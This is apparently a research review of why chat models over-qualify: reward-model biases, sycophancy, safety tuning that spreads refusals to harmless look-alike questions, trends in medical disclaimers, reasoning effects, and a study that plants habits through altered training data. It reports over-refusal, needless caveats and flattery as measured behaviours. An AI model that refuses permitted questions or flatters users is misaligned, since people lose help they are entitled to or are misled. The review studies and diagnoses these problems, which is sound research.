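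Bharadwaj and colleagues also found that reward models exaggerate patterns in their training data. In a sample of that data, people chose an answer with jargon over one without it 54.4% of the time. In the controlled comparisons, the reward models trained on the data favoured jargon far more often than people did. Averaged over the five features, the correlation with preference was −0.12 for people and 0.36 for a reward model. A habit can therefore be strengthened twice, first when the reward model learns from people's choices and again when the chat model learns from the reward model.

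Puri and Prakash's study shows how training could accidentally reward hedging. As a harmless control for their main experiment, they made 1,000 pairs of medical answers and trained two reward models to prefer the politer answer in each pair. The preferred answers averaged 6.05 hedge words and the rejected ones 4.43. This difference isn't evidence that people like hedges, because a language model wrote the pairs and the researchers, not raters, labelled the politer answers as preferred by design.

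After training on such pairs, one of the reward models gave slightly higher scores, on average, to advice with more hedges. On a separate set of advice, the correlation between its scores and the number of hedges rose from 0.07 before training to 0.26 afterwards. The researchers had aimed only at politeness, so this was a small, unintended effect of the training. A chat model trained on those scores might hedge more.

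But the politer answers were also 29% longer, and in 41% of the pairs only the politer answer had an exclamation mark. The number of hedges per 100 tokens was close, at 4.4 and 4.1. In the sample pair that Puri and Prakash print, the rejected answer has more hedges, with "might", "in many cases", "generally" and "usually" in three sentences. The reward model may have learned to favour length or warmth, and some of the longer or warmer answers could also have contained more hedges.

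The newest reward models may not favour length. Fein and colleagues had reward models choose between a wrong answer to a school mathematics problem and a right answer of about 170 or 480 words. The OpenAssistant model chose the right answer more often when it was long, but several newer models chose it more often when it was short. The newer models' developers had trained them on data selected to remove the preference for long answers, and had overcorrected.

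### Agreeing and disagreeing with users

The graders in these studies mostly reward sycophancy, whereas Horn suggested that models quibble with users because they are avoiding it. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The reward model then preferred the answer that agreed with the user in 24% to 63% of cases, depending on the model. In Bharadwaj and colleagues' study, judge models chose flattering answers about 75% to 85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

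Training on such preferences should produce too much agreement. If developers then overcorrected, as happened with length, models could start to disagree needlessly. Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to remove biases from reward models by training them on extra pairs in which the answer with the unwanted feature always lost. This worked well for vagueness and jargon. For flattery, the reward models already chose the flattering answer less often than people did, and the extra training raised their rate of disagreement with people from 40.6% to 44.4%.

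A reward model corrected in this way might score "a weaker version of that is plausible" above a simple "yes", because the simple answer looks more like flattery. This would fit Horn's complaint well, but it is a guess, because the study measured how reward models scored flattering answers and didn't train a chat model to see whether it began to quibble.

### Short answers and long ones

The two sets of findings could be compatible. Perhaps graders penalize "I'm not sure" in a short factual answer because it makes the answer sound weak, but reward qualifications in a long answer because they make it look thorough. A model trained on such grades would sound too certain when naming a capital city and too cautious when writing an essay.

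The evidence for this is indirect, because none of the studies compares the same kind of qualification in short and long answers. The studies that found a penalty on doubt used mostly short answers and statements about the model's own confidence. Those that found a preference for longer and vaguer text used fuller answers, and neither length nor vagueness is the same as qualification.

One result counts against the idea that reward models favor answers that look careful. Fein and colleagues removed the direction for doubt from their reward models, then compared the original and adjusted versions on a broad collection of prompts about safety, reasoning and general chat. Where the two versions disagreed about which response was better, another model rated the adjusted version's choice as expressing significantly more uncertainty. So the original models penalized doubt beyond one-line factual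 answers. But "expressing uncertainty" may describe "I'm not sure" much better than it describes a sentence about the limits of a study.

To test this directly, researchers could take correct short factual answers and correct long explanations and write four versions of each: one unchanged, one with an expression of personal doubt, one with a true but needless qualification, and one with a neutral sentence of the same length. If the idea is right, personal doubt should lower the scores of short answers, and the needless qualification should score higher than the neutral sentence in long answers but not in short ones. If the two scored the same in long answers, graders would be rewarding length alone.

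The test should include people as well as reward models, because the two often disagree. In Liao and colleagues' study, the PhD students who judged most of the added qualifications redundant could check them against the full papers. Raters who compare two long answers quickly may not check that closely, and could take the same sentences as a sign of care. If raters are also following a developer's written rules, they may prefer caveats because the developer asked them to.

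## Caution that developers asked for

Some of the qualifications that annoy users follow rules that developers wrote, so they aren't training artefacts. But a model can learn such a rule too broadly and apply caution meant for dangerous questions to harmless ones that look similar. That extra caution would be a training artefact, because developers didn't ask for it.

Most of the evidence concerns refusals, and some of it concerns disclaimers. Very little concerns hedges about truth or needless distinctions.

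### What the developers' documents ask for

OpenAI's 2024 Model Spec ranks answers to a factual question in the same order as Fein and colleagues do, and places giving no answer between a hedged right answer and a hedged wrong one. Under this ranking, hedging a right answer is a small fault. As the earlier scoring example showed, a ranking like this doesn't determine how often a model should hedge.

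OpenAI asked for answers to medical, legal and financial questions to include a concise disclaimer about the limits of the model's advice, with a suggestion to see a professional where appropriate.

In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic similarly asks the model to express as much confidence as it has, and no more. On contested political questions, Anthropic wants Claude to give balanced information and, by default, keep its own opinions to itself, but to state clear facts plainly even if some people dislike them. The constitution also lists needless caveats and unrequested moralising among the faults of an over-cautious assistant.

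Both companies therefore ask for qualification in some places and call it a fault in others. Neither says how often a model should qualify, so the model has to learn when to do it from examples and grades. The documents are a good explanation for a disclaimer on a medical answer or a neutral answer about an election, but a much poorer one for Horn's example, because neither company asks its models to offer a weaker version of a claim that was fine as it stood.

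Training could also produce evasive answers without any rule about hedging. If graders mark down every answer that seems to favour one side in a war, a vague answer is one of the few ways to avoid a low score.

### How caution spreads to harmless questions

Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues showed in *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs* (2023) that caution can spread in this way. They added 100 to 2,000 safety examples to 20,000 ordinary instructions with answers, and fine-tuned a small Llama model on each mixture. Most of the safety examples paired a harmful request with a refusal written by GPT-3.5. Adding 500 to 1,000 safety examples was enough to make the model's answers much less harmful.

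But with 2,000, the model gave over-cautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless questions, such as "Where can I shoot a photo?" Its scores on standard ability tests hardly changed, so developers who checked only those tests would have missed the problem.

The 50 questions came from an early version of *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023). The full version has 250 harmless questions that resemble dangerous ones. Meta's largest Llama 2 chat model, with its original system prompt, fully refused 38% of these 250 questions and partly refused another 21.6%. OpenAI's GPT-4 fully refused 6.4% and partly refused 2%.

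Of these behaviours, partial refusals are the most like needless caveats. When the researchers asked about killing time at an airport, Llama 2 first declined to promote harmful or illegal activities and then suggested ways to pass the time. It partly refused 68% of the questions that used a figure of speech like this one. The researchers attribute this to the models being too sensitive to particular words.

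Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Discern Truth from Falsehood*, offer a more exact explanation. Training on one question changes the model's weights, and those weights also produce its answers to every other question. In simplified form, one training step on a harmful question $x$ with a refusal $r$ changes the log-probability of the same refusal to another question $x'$ by roughly

$$\Delta \log \pi(r \mid x') \approx \eta\; \nabla_\theta \log \pi(r \mid x') \cdot \nabla_\theta \log \pi(r \mid x)$$

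Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights and $\eta$ for the size of the step. Each gradient $\nabla_\theta$ is the direction to move the weights to make the refusal more likely. If refusing the two questions takes nearly the same change in the weights, teaching the model to refuse one also teaches it to refuse the other.

Suppose a model starts with a 1% chance of refusing any question, and training adds 7 to the log-odds of refusing harmful questions, which raises that chance to 92%. If 70% of the log-odds increase carries over to a harmless question that looks similar, the chance of refusing it rises to 58%. If 10% carries over to an ordinary question, the chance rises to 2%.

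Lu and colleagues repeated the 2023 recipe on three newer models, with 20,000 ordinary examples and 1,000 refusals. Refusals of harmful questions and of harmless look-alikes rose together. The two larger models eventually refused over 90% of the harmful questions, but also over 20% of the look-alikes. The measured similarity between the two kinds of question stayed high throughout training.

The researchers then added an earlier stage of training that made the model's internal representations of the two kinds of question less similar. They report that this reduced needless refusals and kept the safety benefits. The result supports their explanation because they changed the similarity directly, but one of their five tests of needless refusal used the same 250 XSTest questions as the added training.

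The harmless examples in the training data also affect how far caution spreads. *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (2026) compared about 22,000 general examples with 248 harmless ones that contained the same cues as the harmful requests. The 248 examples gave a better balance between safety and avoiding needless refusals. So a large amount of ordinary data may do little to limit refusals if none of it resembles the harmful requests.

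### The same policy in different words

Developers can also get more caution than they wanted because of how they word the example answers. In *Refuse without Refusal*, Kim and Kim (2026) trained base models on 1,024 ordinary examples and 256 harmful requests, and varied only the answers to the harmful requests. A typical answer opened with a stock refusal ("I'm sorry, but I cannot...") and then explained what was wrong with the request. In other versions, they removed the refusal or the explanation, or changed the wording.

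The table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B. The two sets of harmless questions both resemble harmful ones.

| Answers to harmful requests in the training data | Harmless questions answered (XSTest) | Harmless questions answered (OKTest) | Harmful requests answered (MaliciousInstruct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then explanation | 39% | 41% | 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 44% | 2% |
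| "Thank you for asking!", then explanation | 44% | 46% | 4% |
| One of 15 different refusals, then explanation | 55% | 55% | 2% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 60% | 6% |
| Explanation that names the requested action | 80% | 72% | 5% |

Removing the stock refusal led the model to answer 71% of harmless XSTest questions, up from 39%, but also a few more harmful requests. The judge model didn't count answers that were partial refusals or overly cautious, so these figures reflect some excessive caveats as well as outright refusals.

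The result for "Thank you for asking!" is the most surprising, since the phrase expresses no caution. Kim and Kim put it at the start of every safety answer, and the trained model then held back on many more harmless questions than it did without the phrase. They conclude that repeated wording encourages a model to react to superficial features of a question. If that is right, a stock disclaimer in the example answers could have a similar effect.

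They also examined which part of a question most affected the start of the answer. For the model trained on stock refusals, that part was a risky-looking word in 48 of 79 harmless questions. For the model trained only on explanations, it was nearly always a part that carried the question's meaning, and never a risky-looking word.

In another experiment, they added the stock refusal only to the roughly 51 training answers whose requests contained a particular word. When the word was "shoot", the model answered 72% of harmless questions containing it, compared with 88% for the model trained without stock refusals. Its results for "drug", "kill" and "steal" hardly changed.

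The effect wasn't always limited to the targeted word. The share of harmless questions about money that the model answered fell from 60% to 42% even when the refusals had been attached to a different word. Each word also had only 50 questions, so the smallest targeted effect, a fall from 82% to 76% for "kill", amounts to three questions.

These models are small and had much less training than commercial models. But the experiment is good evidence that example answers can create caution nobody intended, because the same refusal policy produced very different amounts of it. Nobody seems to have run the same experiment with hedges or disclaimers, adding them to answers on risky topics and measuring how often they appear elsewhere.

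If hedging spreads in this way, needless hedges should be most common on questions that resemble the ones where developers wanted caution. Answers about cooking chicken should contain more of them than answers about chess openings. Horn doesn't mention such a pattern, and this spread would explain his complaint only if models had learned to treat users' opinions in general as risky.

### Lambert on who is to blame

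Nathan Lambert argues in *Over Optimization*, a chapter of his book on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), that developers' guidelines for training data, combined with the training methods, set the balance between safety and other abilities. He considers it inaccurate to blame "too much RLHF" (preference training with a reward model), as many people did when chat models refused to explain how to "kill" a computer process in 2023. He adds that system prompts also played a part, and that a finished model may differ from what its developers planned.

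In his lecture *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Lambert attributes most of these failures to "an overly cautious period of development", when safety was one of the things developers could really steer with RLHF. He says the problem faded very fast.

Lambert is probably right that the training method didn't require so much caution, since the result depends on the data and rewards. But the outcome may have been less deliberate than he suggests. A company that wants its model to be cautious about weapons may not intend it to refuse questions about balloons, as one of Kim and Kim's models did after training on stock refusals.

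In the same lecture, he also lists hedging among the signs of over-optimisation, which happens when training keeps raising the reward model's score after the answers have stopped getting better for users. On this view, some caution comes from what developers asked for and some from a reward that measures it badly.

### What changed between versions

If developers can quickly reduce a kind of caution, it can't be an unavoidable result of training a chat model. In its March 2026 announcement of GPT-5.3 Instant, for example, OpenAI said users had told it that GPT-5.2 Instant refused questions it could have answered safely, or sounded overly cautious and preachy. It said the new model has fewer refusals and moralising openings. The announcement gives no rate for caveats and doesn't explain how OpenAI made the change.

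The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.3 Instant for smoother everyday conversations and better search* reports that the accompanying safety document shows some trade-offs, so some of the old caution may have been useful.

OpenAI's own sample answers suggest that needless contrasts remained when the caveats disappeared. When asked about a baseball transfer, the old model wrote that it was "not just a signing" but a signal about the sport's economics. The new model wrote that its chosen transfer "isn't just about the Dodgers getting better", but about where the system is heading. Both models also ended their answers to a question about dating by listing possible problems and saying that these were very different. A few examples chosen for an announcement can't show how often this happens, but they fit the idea that caveats and contrasts have different causes, since OpenAI set out to reduce caveats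 and the contrasts remained.

Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) counted medical disclaimers in *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*. They collected 500 medical questions that people commonly search for. In early 2025 they asked models released between 2022 and 2025 each question three times.

| Year of release | Answers with a disclaimer |
|---|---|
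| 2022 (GPT-3.5 Turbo only) | 26.3% |
| 2023 | 12.4% |
| 2024 | 7.5% |
| 2025 | 0.97% |

The yearly averages combine very different models. In 2024, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers, while two Claude models included one in 7.3% and 2.5%. Comparing models from the same company gives better evidence of change. Google's rate fell to 2.1% with Gemini 2.0 Flash, and OpenAI's fell from 16.5% for GPT-4 to zero for GPT-4.5.

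The researchers also report that the share of answers about medical images that included a disclaimer fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match their results for individual models. Gemini 2.0 Flash included disclaimers in 68.8% of its answers about chest X-rays and over a quarter of those about mammograms and skin. The simple average across the four 2025 models and three kinds of image is about 10%.

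Sharma and colleagues counted statements such as "I am not qualified to give medical advice" as disclaimers, but not suggestions to see a doctor. *Disclaimers and Referral Patterns for Medical Advice Across Urgency Levels* (Reis, Agha-Mir-Salim and colleagues, 2026) counted both. In July 2025, the researchers gave 227 real patients' messages about undiagnosed symptoms to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Grok 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and 97% of the 908 answers indicated that the patient should consult a professional. So statements such as "I'm not a doctor" became rare in answers to common searches, but models still very often told people who described symptoms to see a doctor.

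All four models gave stronger referrals for more urgent cases, so this advice wasn't simply a stock phrase. Some of it may still have been excessive, because GPT-4o, Claude and Grok mostly advised seeing a professional outright, without adding "if it gets worse", even when symptoms were mild enough for self-care or a delayed check. A language model rated the answers, and its ratings had moderate to substantial agreement with those of two doctors.

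Other studies found many more explicit disclaimers than Sharma and colleagues did. In *Potential and Pitfalls of Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026), GPT-4o included one in 96.9% of its answers about children's hip X-rays, whereas Sharma and colleagues found rates between 0% and 11.7% for versions of the same model on mammograms. In *Discordance Between Textual Reasoning and Visual Interpretation in Large Language Models*, which covered back pain, Claude 4.5 Sonnet included a health disclaimer in every answer to a written question and in none of its answers about images. The rates vary so much that it is risky to claim that medical disclaimers have disappeared in general.

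Models may also need fewer disclaimers as they improve. Among the models that Sharma and colleagues tested on images, those that diagnosed more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers (a correlation of −0.64), as the real-uncertainty account predicts. But newer models are often both more accurate and different in style, so the correlation can't show that greater accuracy caused the drop in disclaimers.

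Without any new training, instructions can change how often a model refuses or adds caveats. After Röttger and colleagues, among others, criticised Llama 2, Meta stopped recommending the model's original system prompt. Without that prompt, full refusals on XSTest fell from 38% to 14% and partial refusals from 21.6% to 15.6%. In *Assessing large language models as assistive tools in medical consultations*, a study of questions about Kawasaki disease, GPT-4o gave a disclaimer or advised seeing a professional in 1.3% of answers with one style of prompt and around 70% with another.

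These changes show that developers can adjust how much caution a model expresses, but not which step set the original level. A company may change the pretraining text, the example answers, the reward model and the system prompt between versions. Sharma and colleagues used the models through the API, which usually leaves out the consumer app's system prompt, so the differences they found probably came from the models themselves, but any stage of training could have caused them.

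A quick reduction also can't show whether the earlier caution was unintended. OpenAI may never have wanted so many caveats, or it may have wanted them and changed its mind after users complained.

### Did training against flattery teach models to quibble?

Horn's first suggestion was that models find fault with users' claims to avoid sycophancy. Developers had a reason to train against sycophancy. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o praise almost anything users told it, then withdrew it within days. According to Lambert's lecture, the update had this effect because a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings outweighed the main rewards. Anthropic also instructs Claude, in its constitution, not to flatter people.

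Caution about users' opinions could spread the way refusals do. Suppose a developer tries to teach a model to correct false claims by training it on thousands of conversations in which a user makes one and the assistant corrects it. The model may learn to correct claims in general, not just false ones. When a user says something true, the model can't find a real error, so it objects to the wording or offers a narrower version.

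There seems to be no published test of this. The closest is Bharadwaj and colleagues' attempt to train flattery out of reward models, which didn't extend to a chat model.

The timing is also weak evidence. The complaints about Claude Opus 4.8 came after the GPT-4o episode, but users may have noticed the extra flagging of uncertainties that Anthropic had announced.

The work on refusals suggests a way to test where quibbling comes from. If quibbling spreads from training examples in which the assistant corrects a falsehood, developers should be able to reduce it by adding similar conversations in which the user is right and the assistant just agrees. If those examples made no difference, the habit would probably have another source.

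## Habits that arise while an answer is generated

Training sets a model's weights, and they stay fixed while people use it. Its hedging can still change from one answer to the next, because each new word depends on the developer's instructions, the conversation, any reasoning the model has written, and the answer so far. Part of the habit might therefore arise during generation.

Instructions clearly change how often a model qualifies its answers. The evidence for the other possible causes is mostly indirect, because those studies measured something close to hedging rather than hedging itself.

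### Writing without a delete key

A language model produces an answer $y$ to a question $x$ one token at a time. The probability of the whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi(y_t \mid x,\, y_{<t})$$

Once a model has written "Antibiotics never help anyone with a cold", it can't go back and delete "never". It can only add something like "They can treat a bacterial infection that follows one." A human writer would fix the first sentence, and readers would see only the corrected version.

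This could explain qualifications that follow an overstatement, but it doesn't fit "not X but Y" well. A model that writes "This is not a course. It is a journey" hasn't called it a course, so there is no overstatement to correct. Horn's example fits better, because a model that has begun with "the literal claim is wrong" may need the second half of the sentence to soften a verdict that was too harsh.

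Boggia thinks that forced corrections are rare, because a well-trained model usually picks the right word the first time. He thinks left-to-right writing matters because it lets habits from training reach the reader unedited. He also cites Juzek and Ward's study of overused words such as "delve", which found no evidence that the models' architecture or their method of choosing words caused the overuse. That study looked at single words, not at hedges or contrasts.

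If models over-qualify because they can't revise, letting them revise should help, but the purpose of the revision seems to matter more than the chance to revise. When Liao and colleagues had recent GPT models review and revise their own paragraphs, the models retracted many of the authors' claims. When Boggia instead added a second pass to recast each draft in affirmative form, the rate of "not X but Y" constructions his detector found fell from 59.9 per 10,000 words to zero.

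Base and tuned models both write from left to right, so that constraint can't by itself explain the differences between them. The Llama base models used several features of style at roughly human rates, while the tuned versions used them far more often.

### Earlier hedges and longer answers

Hedges already in a text can make further hedges more likely, because they suggest a cautious writer. Suppose a model treats a text as 20% likely to come from a cautious writer, who hedges in 40% of sentences, and 80% likely to come from a plain writer, who hedges in 10%. The first sentence then has a 16% chance of containing a hedge. If it does, a cautious writer becomes more likely, and the chance for the second sentence rises to 25%. It reaches 34% after two hedged sentences in a row and 38% after three.

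In this simple example, the chance of hedging cannot exceed 40%. Earlier hedges can raise a model's hedging rate to that of the most cautious writing it has learned, but no higher.

Some evidence suggests that a style can carry over from the context in this way. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, gave ordinary chat models examples of slow, exploratory reasoning. The models' stated confidence then matched their accuracy better, although their weights hadn't changed. Lin and colleagues found that base models picked up an assistant's style from three example answers. Neither study followed hedging through a conversation. Researchers could test whether hedging carries over by asking a model the same question after a hedged exchange and after a plain one.

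Longer answers also leave more room for hedges, and a few words from the user can make an answer longer. *Wrong with Confidence* included 50 harmless medical questions, which the researchers asked alone or after a phrase such as "As a physician, I need to know:". Stating an identity, whether patient, physician or researcher, made answers about 45% longer. The researchers didn't count the hedges in these answers, but as an illustration, if hedges appeared at random at an average rate of one per 200 words, making a 200-word answer 45% longer would raise its chance of containing a hedge from 63% to 77%.

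However, length can't explain a higher rate of qualification per word. In Liao and colleagues' revision task, GPT-6 Astra added far more ungrounded qualifications per 100 words than the human authors did.

### Reasoning before the answer

Reasoning models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this trace often contains words like "wait", "maybe" and "however". The answer depends on the trace, so this style could carry over into the answer. The model may also think of exceptions while reasoning and then mention them whether or not the user needs them.

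Reasoning traces contain more doubt than ordinary answers do. *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive* (Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) compared reasoning models with ordinary chat models from the same families, using 15 small open models and 15,282 responses to test questions. GPT-4o, used as a judge, found expressions of doubt or confusion in 25–85% of the reasoning models' responses and 4–28% of the chat models'. It found self-correction in roughly 21–55% and 3–15%, respectively.

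This doubt was a poor indicator of error. Across the text-only tests, responses that expressed doubt were right 13.9 percentage points less often than those that didn't, but this could be because hard questions led to both doubt and mistakes. When the researchers compared eight responses to each of 250 mathematics problems from the reasoning version of Qwen3-4B, responses with and without doubt were about equally accurate.

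These comparisons involve separately trained models, so they can't isolate the effect of reasoning. The judge also read the whole output, including doubts that the model had resolved before it answered. Counting words from a fixed list would miss some doubt, because reasoning models have different vocabularies for it, according to *SELFDOUBT* (2026).

A better comparison uses the same model with reasoning on and off. *Entertain, then Cancel* (Kou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) does this to study how models interpret "some" and "or". One question was whether someone who says "Some boys play" believes that not all boys play. Most people would say yes, though the sentence is strictly true even if all of them play.

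Reasoning made the strict reading of "some", "or", or both more common in 30 of 40 open models and had the opposite effect in four. High reasoning effort reduced how often GPT-5 gave "some" its everyday reading by 20.6 percentage points compared with minimal effort. The result for Claude Sonnet 4.6 depended on the answer format.

The researchers also cut the reasoning traces short at various points and made the model answer immediately. With no trace, Qwen3-8B chose the everyday reading of "some" 35.8% of the time. This rose to 52.0% after 128 tokens of reasoning and fell to 1.1% by the end of the trace. So a trace can change the final answer a great deal while the weights stay the same.

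A model that checks what words strictly mean might be more likely to object to "the literal claim", as in Horn's example. The study doesn't test this, and part of it suggests the opposite, because a strict reading makes claims with "some" easier to accept: "some elephants are mammals" is then true. Reasoning also helped Qwen3 models with at least 4 billion parameters understand figures of speech, so it didn't make them more literal in general.

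Three other studies bear on the question, but none of them measures hedging in ordinary answers with reasoning on and off.

In *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, Madur (2026) gave 100 moral scenarios to five models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Turning reasoning on changed the yes-or-no verdict in 1–9% of scenarios, depending on the model, and the ethical theory the model named as its basis in 9–19%. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because answers also varied when Madur repeated a question with the same settings. The models had to give a verdict, so they couldn't respond with only qualifications. Average reasoning length ranged from 33 tokens for Claude to 2,639 for Qwen3.5.

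Yoon and colleagues asked models to choose one of ten confidence levels, from "almost no chance" to "almost certain". Their comparison of Qwen3-32B with reasoning on and off would be very useful, but their figures for the reasoning mode are identical to those for another model, QwQ, on every test, apparently because of a copying error. Excluding Qwen3, reasoning models were better calibrated than non-reasoning models in 27 of 30 comparisons, but the models compared were trained separately. The non-reasoning models were mostly overconfident, so better calibration there meant expressing less certainty.

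Switching off a model's reasoning mode may not stop it from reasoning. *Thinking Inertia* (2026) tested six models and found that they often still wrote out their reasoning in the visible response, most of all on open-ended questions, where over-qualification is also easiest to see. If the reasoning moves into the answer, words like "wait" and "however" would count as hedges there, and comparing answers with the mode on and off could make reasoning appear to reduce hedging.

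Two earlier results suggest that reasoning isn't the whole explanation. The models in *Wrong with Confidence* ran with reasoning off or at its lowest setting and still hedged on some right answers. In Liao and colleagues' self-review test, Claude Opus 5.5 used extended thinking and retracted very few claims.

### Instructions and sampling settings

A system prompt is part of the text that a model continues, so it can change the style of every answer. A user's request can change an answer's style in the same way, as Zhou and colleagues found when they asked models to express their certainty.

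Boggia tested whether an instruction could reduce "not X but Y" in Italian. Three sizes of Claude (Haiku, Sonnet and Opus) wrote 72 texts, covering four topics in each of three genres. Half of the prompts included an extra line telling the model to write affirmatively and avoid denying one thing in order to replace it with something grander. The table gives matches per 10,000 words.

| Genre | Without the instruction | With the instruction | Reduction | $p$ |
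|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 39.6 | 10.9 | 72% | 0.03 |
| Argument | 56.9 | 17.2 | 70% | 0.004 |
| Promotional text | 32.3 | 16.8 | 48% | 0.43 |

The instruction brought the rates in oratory and argument close to the human rates, which are about 14 for oratory, based on a small set of speeches, and about 12 for argument, based on a single author, Cesare Beccaria. Sonnet and Opus stopped using the construction, while Haiku's rate roughly halved. The reduction in promotional text could easily be due to chance.

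The instruction also listed the forms that the detector counts, so a model could have avoided them and still made the same needless contrast in other words, such as "rather than". Boggia didn't check whether the texts kept their content either. The test therefore shows that a model can avoid certain constructions on request, but not that it made fewer needless distinctions.

Sampling settings affect which words a model chooses from those it considers likely. The most familiar setting is temperature, $T$, which changes the probability $p_i$ of each option $i$ as follows:

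$$p_i' = \frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

Suppose a model has a 60% chance of opening with a hedge and a 40% chance of opening plainly. It hedges 60% of the time at a temperature of 1, 69% of the time at 0.5, and every time near 0. If the two chances were reversed, it would never hedge near 0. A low temperature can therefore turn a slight tendency into a fixed habit, or hide it. *Wrong with Confidence* used a temperature of 0, so its counts may differ from what users see at other temperatures.

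Boggia measured how much the use of "not X but Y" varied by chance, though he didn't vary the temperature. For each Italian prompt, he generated six texts and kept the one with the fewest matches. This lowered the average rate from 59.9 to 20.9 per 10,000 words. The habit was therefore common but far from automatic, though he used only two prompts per genre.

### An adapter with adjustable strength

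Boggia also trained a small add-on, called a LoRA adapter, to remove "not X but Y". An adapter leaves a model's original weights $W$ alone and adds a correction, the product of two small matrices $A$ and $B$:

$$W' = W + \alpha BA$$

Only $A$ and $B$ are trained. The user can set the adapter's strength $\alpha$ while generating text, and setting it to 0 turns the adapter off. The adapter adds trained weights, so this isn't strictly a test with fixed weights.

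Boggia trained adapters for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct using pairs of texts with the same content, one with an emphatic contrast and one without. The first adapter, trained with DPO on 570 pairs, learned to rank the training pairs correctly, but the rate of emphatic contrasts in new Italian texts rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. For the second, he used supervised fine-tuning on the plain versions from 797 pairs, and the rate fell by about 98%, from 75.4 to 1.7.

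He then tried the second adapter at five strengths, with six prompts and six texts per prompt.

| Genre | $\alpha = 0$ (off) | $\alpha = 0.25$ | $\alpha = 0.5$ | $\alpha = 0.75$ | $\alpha = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oratory | 64.5 | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Argument | 51.3 | 38.2 | 37.5 | 12.3 | 0.0 |
| Promotional text | 68.5 | 96.0 | 32.7 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| All texts | 61.4 | 55.9 | 23.4 | 6.7 | 4.7 |

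At a strength of 0.75, the rate in argument fell to about the human rate of 12. Oratory reached its human rate at a strength between 0.25 and 0.5, so no single strength suits both genres. In promotional text, the rate rose before it fell. The individual figures are rough because there were 12 texts per genre at each strength and no significance tests, but the overall fall is large.

### Steering the expression of doubt

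Activation steering changes a model's behaviour by adding numbers to its activations as it writes, without changing any weights. Ji and colleagues applied it to the doubt that Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B express in their answers. They asked each model trivia questions with a prompt that encouraged it to express uncertainty, and another model rated how doubtful the answers sounded.

They then took the activations at the last token of each question and averaged them separately for the questions with the most and the least doubtful answers. The difference between the two averages, scaled to length 1, gives a direction $r$ for each layer of the network. To steer the model, they added a multiple of it to the activations $h$:

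$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha r$$

The answers sounded more doubtful when $\alpha$ was positive and more certain when it was negative. The effect appeared in all three models, though it was weaker in Qwen. A direction found with one set of trivia questions also worked on two other sets, so it wasn't tied to particular facts.

The researchers also used steering to bring the model's wording closer to its internal uncertainty. On average, the share of questions that Llama answered confidently but incorrectly fell from 32.4% to 22.3%. But the share it declined to answer rose from 19.1% to 27.9%, and the share it answered correctly fell from 48.5% to 46.4%. Expressed doubt rose much more on wrong answers (from 0.49 to 0.61 on a scale from 0 to 1) than on right ones (from 0.17 to 0.20).

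This is strong evidence that the amount of doubt a model expresses can change while its weights stay the same. The evidence comes from short answers to trivia questions and concerns refusals to answer and phrases like "I'm not sure". Disclaimers and needless distinctions may depend on other directions or on none. Boggia suggests looking for a direction for "not X but Y" phrasing, but hasn't tested the idea.

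### Removing a habit and explaining it

A habit that one line of instruction can remove isn't necessarily superficial or caused by the prompt. A one-line instruction can also make a model answer in French, but that doesn't explain why it answered in English before. Similarly, Boggia's instruction shows that Claude can write speeches with far fewer emphatic contrasts, but not why it uses so many when nobody mentions them.

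Adapters and steering may also remove a habit by suppressing it, without reversing the training that produced it. Ji and colleagues found their direction in instruction-tuned models, so it could have formed in pretraining, when the models learned how people express doubt, or later. Researchers would also have to look for it in the base models to find out when it formed.

These results show that a model can write without the habit. They also make left-to-right generation a less likely cause, since the models still wrote one token at a time when the habit disappeared.

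Training can also change the conditions under which a model writes, such as by teaching it to give longer answers or to reason first. A habit that starts in the reasoning may then become part of the model's default behavior. Kou and colleagues measured how the open model OLMo-3 interpreted "some" without reasoning at different stages of training. The base model chose the everyday meaning 75.6% of the time, compared with 39.7% after supervised fine-tuning on reasoning traces and 32.1% after the final stage of reinforcement learning.

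Reasoning made less and less difference as training went on. It lowered the everyday reading by 32.1 percentage points after preference training, but by only 2.6 after the final stage. The study compares saved versions of one model, so it can't show that the reasoning traces caused the new default. If hedging followed the same course, switching off a model's reasoning would no longer remove a habit that began in the reasoning.

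## Controlled comparisons: what has been tried and what each account predicts

Most of the comparisons so far involve models that differ in several ways at once. A controlled comparison changes one part of the training and keeps the rest the same. Researchers have done this with habits they deliberately trained into models and with models' tendency to give in to users. These experiments show that a small part of the training data can create a verbal habit, and that a habit can come from data in which nobody would notice it. None of them identifies what causes needless hedging in an ordinary chat model.

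### Planting a habit on purpose

Bhalla and colleagues taught a model several verbal habits, then tested ways to stop it from learning them. They started with the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and Dolci, a public dataset with about 2.15 million example answers for SFT and 259,922 preference pairs for DPO.

For each habit, the researchers had about 5% of the example answers (87,000) rewritten to show it, and replaced about 5% of the preference pairs (13,680). GPT-4.1 mini wrote both answers in each new pair from the same template. The chosen answer showed the habit, and the rejected one answered the same question neutrally.

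The habits included formality, cheerfulness, overconfidence and bringing goblins into explanations. The most relevant was "conflict avoidance", which the researchers define as declining to take positions on contested questions. They also ask for stacked hedges in their instruction for producing it, so the habit combines hedging with refusal to take a side.

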